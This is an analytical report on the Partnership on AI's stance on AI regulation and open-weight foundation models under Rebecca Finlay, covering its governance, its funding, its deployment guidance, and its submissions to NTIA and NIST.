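# The Partnership on AI's positions on AI regulation and open models under Rebecca Finlay

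## What the Partnership on AI is and how it speaks for companies and civil society

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a San Francisco non-profit that brings AI companies together with civil society groups, universities and media organisations to write guidance on how to build and use artificial intelligence. It dates from 2016. Its first investors were Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Google with its laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. By November 2025 it had 140 member organisations, which it calls partners, in 17 countries, as Kertscher reported in *Fostering a trustworthy AI* (2025). Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists partners including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), UNICEF, the BBC and South Korea's AI safety institute. It does not list Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers.

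Rebecca Finlay has led PAI since February 2021, when the board made her acting executive director. She came from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, where she ran public policy and founded a programme on AI and society, and she had sat on PAI's board since early 2020. The board made her chief executive in October 2021. Its chair, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, wrote in *Rebecca Finlay named as CEO* that the vote was unanimous.

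Much of what PAI has told governments under Finlay concerns foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example, and EU law calls the category general-purpose AI models. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model. An open model is one whose developer publishes at least the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives access only through its own products or a controlled service. Openness comes in degrees, since a developer may also publish the training data and code.

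Governments can set binding rules for such models, which a public authority enforces, or leave developers to voluntary frameworks, which are published practices that a company may adopt or drop without legal consequence. But a legislature can write a voluntary practice into law, and a regulator can accept adherence to a voluntary code as evidence of compliance. PAI's main text on foundation models, the Model Deployment Guidance of October 2023, is a voluntary framework, and much of the argument over PAI is about whether such frameworks lead towards binding rules or replace them.

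### How PAI arrives at a position

PAI told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) in March 2024 that it invites people from across the AI community to share what they know, then combines their knowledge into guidance (Partnership on AI, 2024). The NTIA, a US agency, had asked for comments on open models. PAI worked with people from more than 40 institutions on its Model Deployment Guidance. PAI's staff write its policy papers, and PAI publishes them in its own name.

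PAI opened the submission by stating that it was "not an industry or trade group nor an advocacy organization". It added that the text was "not intended to reflect the view of any particular Partner organization".

On these terms, PAI can give a government its views without getting 140 organisations to sign them, and it can take positions that some of them dislike. In the same submission, it endorsed an open letter defending open models. Two partners had led the letter: the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Partners remain free to file whatever submissions they like.

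PAI's claim that it is not an advocacy organisation is harder to accept. It urged NTIA to promote voluntary frameworks, including PAI's own, and to place special restrictions on open models only where the evidence shows a special risk. Asking a government for particular policies is advocacy in the ordinary sense of the word, though PAI can fairly say that its members did not instruct it to ask.

This arrangement hides disagreement among partners. In the same NTIA inquiry, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank and PAI partner, advised against any restrictions on open models, arguing that they would fail to address the risks and would slow innovation. PAI had left open the possibility of restrictions. CDT's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), addressed to that year's UK summit on AI safety, pressed in the opposite direction, calling for "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory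 or voluntary measures". Four months later PAI recommended voluntary measures to NTIA. The two positions can be reconciled, because PAI also wrote that it meant its guidance to complement regulation, not replace it. But an official who read only PAI's submission would not learn how far apart its partners stood, or which companies had shaped the text and which had objected.

### The policy staff and the steering committee

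Stephanie Ifayemi founded PAI's policy department in 2022, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British forum on AI standards. PAI's *Workstream* page for policy includes six responses to four US agencies between June 2023 and June 2024, on subjects including AI accountability and campaign advertising.

In October 2023 PAI added a Policy Steering Committee to advise it. In the announcement, *The AI Community Must Align on Safety*, PAI wrote that it had chosen the members to foster "constructive disagreement", and it listed the choice between binding and non-binding rules among the questions policymakers still had to settle. The committee now has 21 members, whom PAI's *Public Policy* page lists by name and employer. They are grouped by sector below.

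| Sector | Where the members work | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Microsoft, Apple, IBM, Hugging Face, Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, the law firm A&O Shearman, Cardinal AI | 8 |
| Civil society | CDT, Data & Society, WITNESS, Humane Intelligence, Asociación por los Derechos Civiles | 5 |
| Research institutes and think tanks | Institute for Advanced Study, Mila, CEPS, Brookings | 4 |
| Other | BBC, OECD, the standards bodies CEN/CENELEC and VDE, Gates Foundation | 4 |

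Some of these placements are debatable (Data & Society is a research institute as well as a critic of the industry), but moving one or two would not change the overall balance. Companies are the largest group but fall well short of a majority. Half of them are banks, law firms and similar businesses, interested in foundation models mostly as customers or advisers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon are all partners but have no seat on the committee, and no trade union has one either. The committee only advises, so its makeup indicates whom PAI listens to on policy but not whose view prevails.

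### Finlay's account of the role

Finlay has said more than once that self-regulation is not sufficient by itself. In June 2023 she gave a podcast interview to the Tällberg Foundation, a Swedish-founded forum on global issues. *Can AI Be Regulated?* (2023), the foundation's article based on the interview, contrasts her view with that of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who held that only self-regulation was possible. The article paraphrases her as saying that self-regulation is "not enough". In her own words, she wanted "a whole spectrum of ways" for policymakers to intervene, together with responses from outside government. She still saw a role for self-regulation, arguing that unless researchers learn to regulate themselves and assess risks in advance, nobody will manage to instil the habit later.

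Finlay gave her fullest statement in November 2024, in a podcast transcribed in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Sharing AI Mistakes*. Co-host Sam Ransbotham suggested that PAI was probably working with people who would behave well anyway, and asked how it reached the others. Finlay answered that none of PAI's work "in any way should stop appropriate regulation", and that she had always supported governments that act on harms. She said PAI's role was to help willing organisations "to know what 'good' looks like", to give civil society and academics a say in what counts as good, and to help policymakers see where regulation would be useful.

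So PAI offers guidance to companies willing to follow it, and the law has to deal with the rest. This position is coherent, but it more or less concedes Ransbotham's point, because it gives PAI no hold over a company that does not want to listen. The word "appropriate" is also broad enough that a company lobbying against a particular bill can still say it favours appropriate regulation. Finlay named no specific duty in that interview that she would put into law for foundation models. The closest she came was asking what it would mean to have a disclosure regime for very large models like the one in financial services.

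She had written in similar terms after the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where she chaired a roundtable on what national policymakers should do. In Partnership on AI's post *UK AI Safety Summit*, she rejected a binary choice between regulation and innovation and counted laws among the tools governments have. She also placed PAI in the "civil society contingent" at the summit.

Others also classify PAI as civil society. The OECD's expert profile *Rebecca Finlay* lists her under "Civil society". In May 2026 the philanthropic fund Humanity AI gave PAI $500,000, which Partnership on AI (2026) announced as part of a first round of funding for civil society organisations. The hosts of the London Futurists podcast saw PAI differently in 2023 and titled their interview with Finlay *How to make AI safe, according to the tech giants*. The label matters because, at a summit with few places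 for civil society, PAI may be taking one of them even though companies helped to found it and still help to fund it.

### Company money and the limits of consensus

Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, resigned from PAI in October 2020, a few months before Finlay took over. When it joined about a year earlier, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence* that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards as well. In its resignation letter, Access Now reported "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play within PAI" and said it had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also criticised PAI's publications. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, but saw no prospect of PAI supporting one because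 the partners' views differed so radically.

The complaint about publications would apply even if PAI took no money from companies. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* pointed out that PAI's members at the time included the ACLU, which campaigned for bans on facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft, which were among its best-known vendors. PAI published an educational resource on the technology but took no position on whether anyone should use it. The need for consensus does not always prevent PAI from taking a position. It opposed the use of algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, but that was an easier case because such tools were not a main business of its founding companies.

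Replying for PAI, Terah Lyons, Finlay's predecessor, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time, that PAI had been doing programme work for only two years, and that it decided case by case where taking a stance would have the most effect. She said that PAI's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies but declined to name them, so outsiders could not check the claim. VentureBeat also reported that PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper.

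PAI requires the organisations that support its Synthetic Media Framework, a set of practices for AI-generated media, to write up how they apply it. PAI published 16 of these case studies in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), with OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among the contributors. This partly answers Access Now's complaint, because named companies now describe their conduct in public. But the companies write the descriptions themselves, and it is hard to tell from them what a company would have done without PAI.

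The partnership's membership has also changed. VentureBeat's 2020 article named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members. None of them is on the 2025 partner list, although the ACLU and Data & Society are. Their reasons for leaving may have had nothing to do with Access Now's, but the departure of three well-known rights organisations is a loss for a body that presents itself as a meeting place for companies and civil society.

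Companies supplied 80 per cent of PAI's revenue in 2024 and philanthropy 14 per cent, Partnership on AI reported. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) lists total revenue of $9.0 million and expenses of $8.4 million for that year, which would put the companies' share at roughly $7.2 million. The year before, PAI had run a deficit of $1.5 million. In 2025, 53 per cent of revenue came from companies and 47 per cent from philanthropy. PAI's annual report gives only the shares for 2025, so it is unclear whether companies gave less or foundations gave more. One year may not mean much, as foundation grants are large and irregular. The grants listed in MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* add up to about $3.3 million since 2017, and the biggest was $1 million.

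PAI defends itself by citing the rules in its *Transparency and Governance*. Each for-profit partner makes a yearly contribution, and PAI treats its main corporate funding as general support that no company can earmark for a project. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. Directors approve the overall research strategy and the admission of new partners, but do not decide what a project finds or recommends. PAI says that partners contribute but "never individually dictate". Partnership on AI announced that Jatin Aythora of the BBC succeeded Apple's Jerremy Holland as chair of the board in 2026.

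These measures protect against a company buying a conclusion, which Access Now never alleged had happened. They do less to reduce PAI's dependence on company money. On the 2024 figures, PAI could not have covered a quarter of its costs without that money, and a company that dislikes PAI's overall direction can stop giving. An equal split of the board also doesn't guarantee advocacy groups half the influence, because the non-profit seats can go to universities, foundations and public broadcasters too.

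More recent critics have criticized industry influence in general rather than PAI by name, but some of them work for PAI's partners. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, sat on PAI's steering committee for philanthropy in 2024. She said of the 2023 UK summit that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*. AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI* quotes her colleague Sarah Myers West as saying that "self-regulatory approaches don't work".

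Another partner, the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, makes an argument that applies more directly to PAI's work. The institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* warns that principles an industry develops for itself can become the foundation for law without any democratic process. PAI hopes its own guidance will follow a very similar route. In its 2024 report, it counted citations by NTIA, the State Department and the US standards agency NIST as signs of its influence on policy. PAI can answer that civil society groups, not only companies, help draft its guidance. The strength of that answer depends on how much those groups managed to change in the drafts, which PAI's submission to NTIA, at least, does not indicate.

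## Open and closed models: what PAI recommends and why

PAI advises developers of the most capable models not to publish the weights until they have shown that their safeguards work. It advises governments not to place special restrictions on open models without evidence that openness itself adds risk. PAI set out both positions between October 2023 and November 2024.

### The Model Deployment Guidance

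PAI released its guidance on 24 October 2023, shortly before the UK's AI safety summit, and took public comments until January 2024. The guidance is for model providers, the organisations that train foundation models for others to build on. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) lists 22 guidelines. Five concern research and development, six the period before release, four the period after it, and seven the model's wider effects on society. A provider that followed them all would, among other things, write down its testing plans before starting development, let outside researchers examine the model, set criteria for withdrawing it from service and disclose its environmental impact. Each guideline comes with baseline practices, which PAI suggests as a minimum, and recommended practices that go further.

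The number of guidelines that apply depends on how capable the model is and how the provider releases it. PAI defines three levels of capability. The lowest covers specialised models such as music generators, the middle covers chatbots, image generators and scientific models that people could misuse, and the highest covers "paradigm-shifting or frontier" models. PAI also defines four types of release: open access, which includes at least the weights; restricted access through a controlled service; closed development inside the company; and research release, meant to demonstrate a technique.

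PAI's stated principle is to ask more of providers whose models are more capable or more widely available. On the website where providers generate their own list of guidelines, the provider of a specialised model with open weights gets 10. The provider of a frontier model gets 8 if it keeps the model in-house, 13 if it releases the model for research and all 22 if it offers the model through a controlled service.

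A frontier model with open weights gets no list, although by the same principle its list should be the longest. Instead, the web version, Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, advises providers in two short paragraphs to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access", and adds that open access may become viable later "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated". In a staged rollout, the provider first gives a model to a small group, then widens access as it learns how people use the model.

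PAI defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that significantly advances capabilities beyond the current state of the art. It gives providers four questions to decide whether they have one, and a yes to any of them may be enough:

- Are the model's capabilities significantly more advanced than the current state of the art?
- Does it use far more parameters or computing power than is standard?
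- Does it show signs of self-learning beyond that of current AI?
- Does the provider let it execute commands or act directly in the real world, through interfaces it has released?

A year later, in the restricted-release checklist of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), PAI wrote that a model could count as frontier if it met "at least some" of these criteria. It called the ability to act in the world "agentic AI".

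PAI's examples of the middle level include GPT-4, Claude and Llama. Its caution about frontier models therefore did not apply to the Llama models that Meta had already published. This may help explain why Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research and vice-chair of PAI's board, endorsed the text so warmly. In the launch announcement (Partnership on AI, 2023), she called it one of the most comprehensive frameworks for building and deploying models "through an open approach".

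PAI named the working group behind the guidance, which it had not done for its submission to NTIA. Of the 13 members from outside PAI's staff, eight worked for companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other five came from universities, research institutes and think tanks. Companies that sell access to closed models stand to gain when a respected non-profit advises against releasing frontier models openly, while Meta had the opposite interest. Readers cannot tell from the list whether either interest shaped the wording.

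Two months after the launch, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a policy brief by a largely Stanford-based group (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), described PAI as "recommending against open release for the most capable foundation models". That fairly describes PAI's position on a model's first release, though it leaves out the word "initially" and the possibility of opening the model later. But PAI did not specify which safeguards would be adequate or who would judge them. Under either wording, PAI's recommendation to a provider deciding now is not to publish frontier weights.

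### The NTIA submission and marginal risk

In March 2024 PAI sent a submission to NTIA, which was studying open models as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required. PAI posted it on 27 March. The submission starts from the premise that every foundation model, open or closed, needs measures to reduce its risks. PAI says those measures should fit the model's capabilities and how the provider releases it, be proportionate to the risk, and change as evidence comes in.

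The Partnership on AI recommends two tests for governments. First, any restriction on foundation models must be necessary and proportionate, based on the best available evidence. Second, a restriction that singles out open models must also address a risk that comes from the wide availability of the weights and that closed models pose less or not at all. Researchers call this added risk "marginal risk."

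Suppose people use an open model to make fake videos of election candidates. If they could make the same videos just as easily with a closed service, the harm justifies a rule for both kinds of model. If the closed service would have refused the request or banned the user, the difference counts against openness. PAI cited its own case study on open models and elections, which found that safeguards relying on "good actors" have limits. PAI still thought these safeguards were worth having because they slow the spread of harmful material.

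PAI compared open models with closed models. Bommasani and colleagues also compared them with older technologies such as search engines, and NTIA's eventual report did much the same. If an open model gives dangerous instructions that a closed model would refuse to give but that anyone can find on the web, it adds risk under PAI's comparison but little under the broader one. PAI's test is therefore a little harder on open models than the one NTIA adopted, although PAI presented it as a protection for them.

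PAI said open release might carry extra risk because it is irreversible and hard to monitor. A developer cannot recall weights that others have copied or see what people do with a model on their own machines. PAI considered both problems especially relevant to frontier models, whose dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly. It quoted its own advice on staged rollouts but did not ask NTIA to turn that advice into a rule.

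The letter PAI endorsed, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), was led by CDT and Mozilla and sent to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 25 March 2024. Mozilla (2024) counted nearly 50 signatories. In a passage quoted in Creative Commons' *CC Joins Civil Society Letter Urging U.S. to Support Openness and Transparency* (2024), they acknowledged that openness may sometimes "exacerbate risks from AI". Creative Commons, one of the signatories, added that governments may be able to address such risks by less restrictive means than limiting openness. Endorsing the letter was consistent with PAI's caution about frontier models.

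NTIA received 332 comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The agency concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against defined thresholds and act if the risks grew, if necessary by restricting access to models. It advised against any restriction on the open weights of systems then available. This was very close to what PAI had asked for, but the signatories of the open letter had asked for much the same, so the outcome is weak evidence of PAI's own influence.

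### Sharing responsibility for an open model

With a closed model, one company can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off a user. Once the weights are public, these powers are spread among many organisations, and commenters on PAI's 2023 guidance had asked it to cover those organisations too. On 11 April 2024, PAI and GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers share code, held a workshop on the problem. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) reported the results that July. It describes 15 mitigations, of which ten aim to prevent misuse, two to detect it and three to respond to it. For each mitigation, it names the actor or, often, several actors primarily responsible.

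| Actor | Role | Example | Mitigations with primary responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Train the model and publish its weights | Meta, with Llama 3 | 12 |
| App developers | Build products on the model | Midjourney | 6 |
| Hosting services | Make models available to download or run | Hugging Face | 5 |
| Model adapters | Alter the model for a particular purpose | LMSYS, which made Vicuna from Llama | 1 |

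The low figure for adapters is odd, because they work by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on additional data), and fine-tuning is also how people remove a model's safeguards. Adapters have a supporting role in seven other mitigations, and Srikumar and colleagues suggested that policymakers may need to look more closely at this group as it grows. But an adapter who wants to remove safeguards is unlikely to follow voluntary guidance, so giving adapters more tasks might not achieve much.

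The report's main example is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. The model provider can screen harmful material out of the training data. The provider and anyone who adapts the model can add filters that block such images. A hosting service can enforce its rules against models tailored to produce these images, and an app developer can build in detection and a way for users to report abuse. Social media companies can limit the spread of images that get through.

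If someone downloads the weights, fine-tunes the filter away and runs the model at home, the hosting service cannot see what they do, and no app developer is involved. Apart from whatever the provider kept out of the training data, the only protection left is moderation on the platforms where the images appear, which does nothing if the person shares them privately. The chain works better against casual misuse of apps and hosted models than against a determined abuser with some technical skill.

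Srikumar and colleagues acknowledged most of these weaknesses. They noted that hosting services can more easily discipline people who upload models under an account than people who download them. Licences that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce and may push users towards models with fewer conditions and weaker safety. A developer cannot withdraw the systems that others have built on its weights, and research on safeguards that survive fine-tuning was at an early stage. They also acknowledged that nobody had yet defined the risk thresholds that might weigh against releasing a model openly. PAI had told frontier developers nine months earlier to wait for adequate safeguards, but there was still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards were adequate.

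The example also shows that PAI is most cautious about models whose dangers are largely uncertain, and less cautious about those with the clearest record of harm. Bommasani and colleagues counted intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material among the better documented harms of open models, and pointed out that the image models responsible take far less computing power to train than the large models that some lawmakers wanted to license. PAI's scheme puts image generators in the middle level, where the advice to hold back weights does not apply. If any harm already passes PAI's test for special restrictions on open models, such imagery probably does, but PAI proposed no such restriction in its submission or in the workshop report.

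GitHub had a stake in the subject because it hosts open AI projects, about 1.6 million by its own count. The report includes the objection that reviewing models before upload could turn a hosting service from a neutral platform into a publisher. That concern is reasonable, and it also serves GitHub's interests. In *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), GitHub welcomed the report as a help to policymakers, who in its view often understand closed systems better than open ones.

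### Finlay's case for openness

Two weeks after NTIA reported, Finlay defended open AI in *Innovation & Safety Are Products of Open Source*, an article she wrote with Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla (Finlay and Surman, 2024). They wrote that AI was "too important to be developed in secret" and had to be built in the open. They urged the next US administration to follow NTIA's recommendations and go further. They wanted it to protect privacy, reduce the harm that synthetic media does to vulnerable people, fund public research, computing power and open data, and invest in worker protections and skills.

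Their evidence comes mostly from software. They cited a Harvard Business School paper that estimated the value of widely used open-source software to its users at more than $8 trillion, and projects such as OpenStreetMap, whose maps help disaster responders. These are good reasons to value openness in general, but they are less relevant to publishing the weights of a frontier model. Bommasani and colleagues, who favoured open models, cautioned that such models differ from open-source software, partly because developers build them from data as well as code.

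In the article, Finlay, PAI's chief executive, made the case for openness to a general audience without the main qualification in PAI's own guidance. The article does not mention staged rollouts, restricted access or frontier models, so someone who read nothing else by Finlay would assume that she favoured open release for all models. The omission does not amount to a change of policy, because this was a short opinion piece written with the head of an organisation devoted to open source, and PAI repeated its caution about frontier models three months later.

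### Whether the two positions fit together

PAI can consistently advise developers against doing something while opposing a law that would forbid it. Developers can set aside mistaken advice, and PAI can revise it within months, whereas a mistaken law would bind everyone, including small developers and researchers who pose little risk, and would be slower to correct. Srikumar and colleagues suggested that a provider could withhold a model's weights but still publish its architecture, training data or safety tools, which would satisfy much of what Finlay and Surman wanted.

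The two positions place the burden of proof on different parties. Under the guidance, a provider must show that its safeguards are adequate before it opens a frontier model, while under the NTIA submission the government must have evidence of added risk before it restricts one. When neither can prove its case, PAI advises the provider to wait, but the law PAI prefers would let it publish. If a company ignores that advice, the evidence for a restriction may come from harm that the released weights have already caused, and by PAI's own account nobody can take them back. NTIA acknowledged a version of this difficulty when it warned that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the models.

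The best reply is that closed models tend to reach new capabilities first, so governments can study the dangers in those models before open ones catch up. PAI did not make this argument in its submission, though NTIA recommended measuring how long open models take to catch up. The argument would reconcile PAI's two positions reasonably well if open models continue to trail and closed developers let outsiders test their systems thoroughly.

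Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* presents the three checklists into which PAI condensed its guidance in November 2024. One covers frontier models with restricted access, and another covers frontier models that a company keeps in-house. The only checklist for open release, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, is for models of middle capability. It repeats the advice to stage the release of frontier models. PAI published no checklist for releasing a frontier model openly because it would rather providers did not do this yet. A company that does so anyway has to use the mitigations for less capable models, even though this is when it most needs specific guidance.

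### Which models count as frontier today

The models that meet PAI's definition of "frontier" change as the field advances. PAI has not classified open-weight models that trail the best closed models by some months, but its criteria suggest that one released now would fall outside the definition. Such a model does not advance the state of the art, is not unusually large, and shows no more self-learning than its competitors. Yet it is more capable than every model that existed in 2023, including any whose weights PAI would then have advised a developer to withhold.

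The question about acting in the real world complicates this, because it does not depend on what other models can do. A model with ordinary abilities could count as frontier if its developer also releases an interface through which it runs commands, but the same model may not count if the developer publishes only the weights and leaves others to build the interface. PAI tells providers to choose the higher level when a model does not clearly fit one, which favours caution but does not settle whether such a model is frontier.

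A moving definition avoids covering nearly every new model, as a fixed one soon would, and gives people time to discover problems in closed systems before open ones match them. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safe to publish because a better closed model exists. PAI's condition was that safeguards be shown to work, and the passage of time does not show that.

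People who want tighter limits on open models base their case on what a model can do. IAPS's *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* introduces a paper, led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, that describes a growing potential for misuse alongside the benefits of openness. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that copies of a released model spread quickly, that altering them takes little skill or money, and that Hugging Face carries thousands of versions with every safety guardrail deliberately removed. Transformer put the performance gap between the best open and closed models at about 15 per cent. If the gap is that small, governments that wait for closed models to reveal the dangers will get little warning, which is a reason to tie limits to specific dangerous capabilities, whether or not the model is ahead of its rivals.

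Bommasani and colleagues made the opposing case. They found little evidence that open models added to the risk of biological attacks or disinformation, and argued that governments could often intervene more effectively elsewhere, for instance by screening customers who order biological sequences. They also warned that making developers liable for downstream harm would burden open developers most, because they cannot control how others modify their models. That warning still holds, but the findings on risk are harder to rely on because they assessed 2023 models, and today's are far more capable.

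PAI holds governments to something close to the Stanford group's standard and asks developers for some of the caution Seger recommends. Its position would be stronger if it named the capabilities, in biology or hacking for example, that should delay open release regardless of how a model ranks against others. In 2024, the workshop report called for work on such thresholds. The newest item on PAI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page, which collects this work, dates from 26 November 2024, when PAI announced that it would turn next to AI agents. In July 2026, the online guidance for open frontier models was still the same two paragraphs.

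## US rules: the AI executive order, NIST and what followed

On 30 October 2023, six days after PAI released its Model Deployment Guidance, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order directs federal agencies, and any later president can revoke it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens by contrasting AI's potential with dangers such as fraud, discrimination and disinformation. Its firmest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The provision required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government, according to PBS's *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*.

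Much of the remaining work went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST develops technical standards and methods of measurement. It does not license or fine AI companies, and they can ignore its guidance unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them to follow it. NIST (2023) asked the public for help with three of its tasks under the order. It had to write guidelines for developing and testing AI safely, including by red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It also had to help with a report on ways to identify AI-generated content and a plan for promoting international standards.

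President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report test results. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to finding and managing the harms an AI system might cause, survived because it did not depend on the order. Congress had told NIST to write a voluntary framework in a law passed in January 2021, as Partnership on AI's *PAI Submits Response to NIST's Request for Information* (2021) explained. The framework's survival is a point in favour of voluntary frameworks, but a limited one, because a president could not have revoked the reporting duty by order if Congress had written it into a statute.

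Searches found no statement by PAI or Finlay on the order as a whole, so the evidence for PAI's views on US rules is its submissions to agencies, which began well before the order.

### The submissions of 2021 to 2024

Finlay signed the first of these in August 2021, as acting executive director. NIST was planning its risk framework and wanted to know which existing tools it should take into account. Partnership on AI (2021) offered three: its recommendations on publishing risky AI research responsibly, its ABOUT ML project on documenting machine-learning systems, and the AI Incident Database, which took up most of the letter.

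The database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, real-world harm. Anyone can submit a report. By then it held reports from about 1,200 authors and sources, and it let different groups of experts classify the same incident in different ways. PAI argued that the database already had many of the attributes NIST wanted in its framework, such as being voluntary and non-prescriptive.

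The letter compared the AI Incident Database with the aviation records that have helped make flying so safe, citing an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. But the aviation database belongs to a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and draws on flight logs and expert investigations, while the AI Incident Database depends on what journalists and volunteers happen to notice. The comparison is therefore a rather poor argument for voluntary collection, though it does support collecting incidents.

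NIST published its framework in January 2023. It was voluntary, as PAI had assumed in its letter, but Congress had made that decision before PAI wrote.

In 2023 NTIA, the agency that would later study open models, asked for comments on AI accountability. It sought views on regulation, self-regulation and "assurance", meaning reliable evidence for outsiders that an AI system is legal, effective and safe (NTIA 2023). Partnership on AI (PAI) announced its response on 12 June. Other organisations, including one of PAI's partners, made some blunt arguments about voluntary practice in their responses.

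On 2 February 2024, PAI answered NIST's questions about the executive order. NIST lists about 240 responses, including more than a dozen from PAI partners such as Google, Meta, OpenAI, CDT and Data & Society. Because so many partners also responded separately, it is very hard to attribute a line in a NIST document to PAI. In the same period, PAI held a listening session so that its partners could inform NIST's work on synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered). PAI made its submission to NTIA on open weights in March.

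The clearest evidence that PAI influenced NIST concerns synthetic content. NIST's draft report, AI 100-4, distinguished direct disclosure, which a viewer can see or hear (such as a label on a video), from indirect disclosure, which is embedded in the file for software to read (such as a hidden watermark). In June, Partnership on AI (2024) wrote that this terminology mirrored its own. Some influence is plausible because the draft came after PAI's response and listening session, although PAI itself made the comparison.

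PAI's comments on the draft made eight recommendations, several of them editorial. It asked NIST to use the two terms consistently and to give cryptographically signed metadata (a tamper-evident record of where a file came from) its own section. Its more substantial requests included research on whether labels help audiences understand what they are seeing, and on how often real content carries a fake label or a doctored watermark. It also asked NIST to consider how people online can tell, without giving up privacy, that they are dealing with a human. It did not ask for any of these techniques to become compulsory. NIST published the final version, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024), in November.

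NIST also set up a consortium in February 2024 to involve outside organisations in the work of its new AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models. Partnership on AI says it works with the consortium but does not describe its own contribution.

### PAI and the Trump administration

PAI's first big US submission after the revocation was about research funding. The White House science office and the National Science Foundation were preparing a national plan for AI research, and Partnership on AI (2025) advised them in June to keep all nine strategies of the 2023 plan. Those strategies built on plans from 2016 and 2019, so PAI could present them as bipartisan. It wanted more research on AI agents (systems that act with little supervision), open models, job quality and the compatibility of countries' rules. It offered its deployment guidance, its work on the open-model value chain, the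 AI Incident Database and its guidelines on AI and labour.

PAI's arguments suited the new government. PAI wrote that reducing risk builds trust, trust drives adoption, and adoption is key to American competitiveness. It also argued that international cooperation would "embed US values" in AI and keep authoritarian states from taking the lead. PAI's requests changed less than its reasons, as it still asked for research on AI's ethical and social effects and on non-discrimination, and for continued support for the AI Safety Institute and its consortium.

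In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which favoured faster innovation, more data centres and exports of American AI. Meta and IBM welcomed parts of it, while more than 100 civil society and academic groups signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan". Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* took neither side. PAI liked the plan's support for open models, research on AI's effects on workers, and evaluations by NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute). These measures overlap with PAI's June requests, but many other organisations wanted the same things.

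PAI mainly criticized the plan for doing little to assure people that the private AI systems they use are safe. It called for independent assurance, including testing and other checks on whether a system is secure, transparent and accountable. It also thought the plan neglected risks such as hallucinations (false output presented as fact) and the tendency to treat AI systems as people. On diplomacy, it warned that cooperation is "a two-way street" and that countries that buy American AI will judge it by their own values and rules.

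PAI's criticism was mild and left out some of the most contested parts of the plan. The administration proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI regulations and removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's risk framework, on which PAI had advised. PAI's response discusses neither proposal. An organisation that wants to keep working with NIST has reasons to avoid some disputes, but this is a large omission for one that had told the same government a month earlier to keep funding research on AI's social effects.

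In *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* (2026), Partnership on AI (PAI) called for standard documentation, better public reporting, ways for governments to recognise each other's audits, and a deeper understanding of liability frameworks, the rules on who pays when AI causes harm. PAI drew up the paper with its Policy Steering Committee, which included Google at the time, though Google is not on the committee's current list. PAI published four reports on assurance between February and May, according to its *Resource Library*. No PAI statement turned up on federal override of state AI laws or on the accord that AI companies reached with the White House in September 2026.

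### Whether voluntary frameworks lead to law

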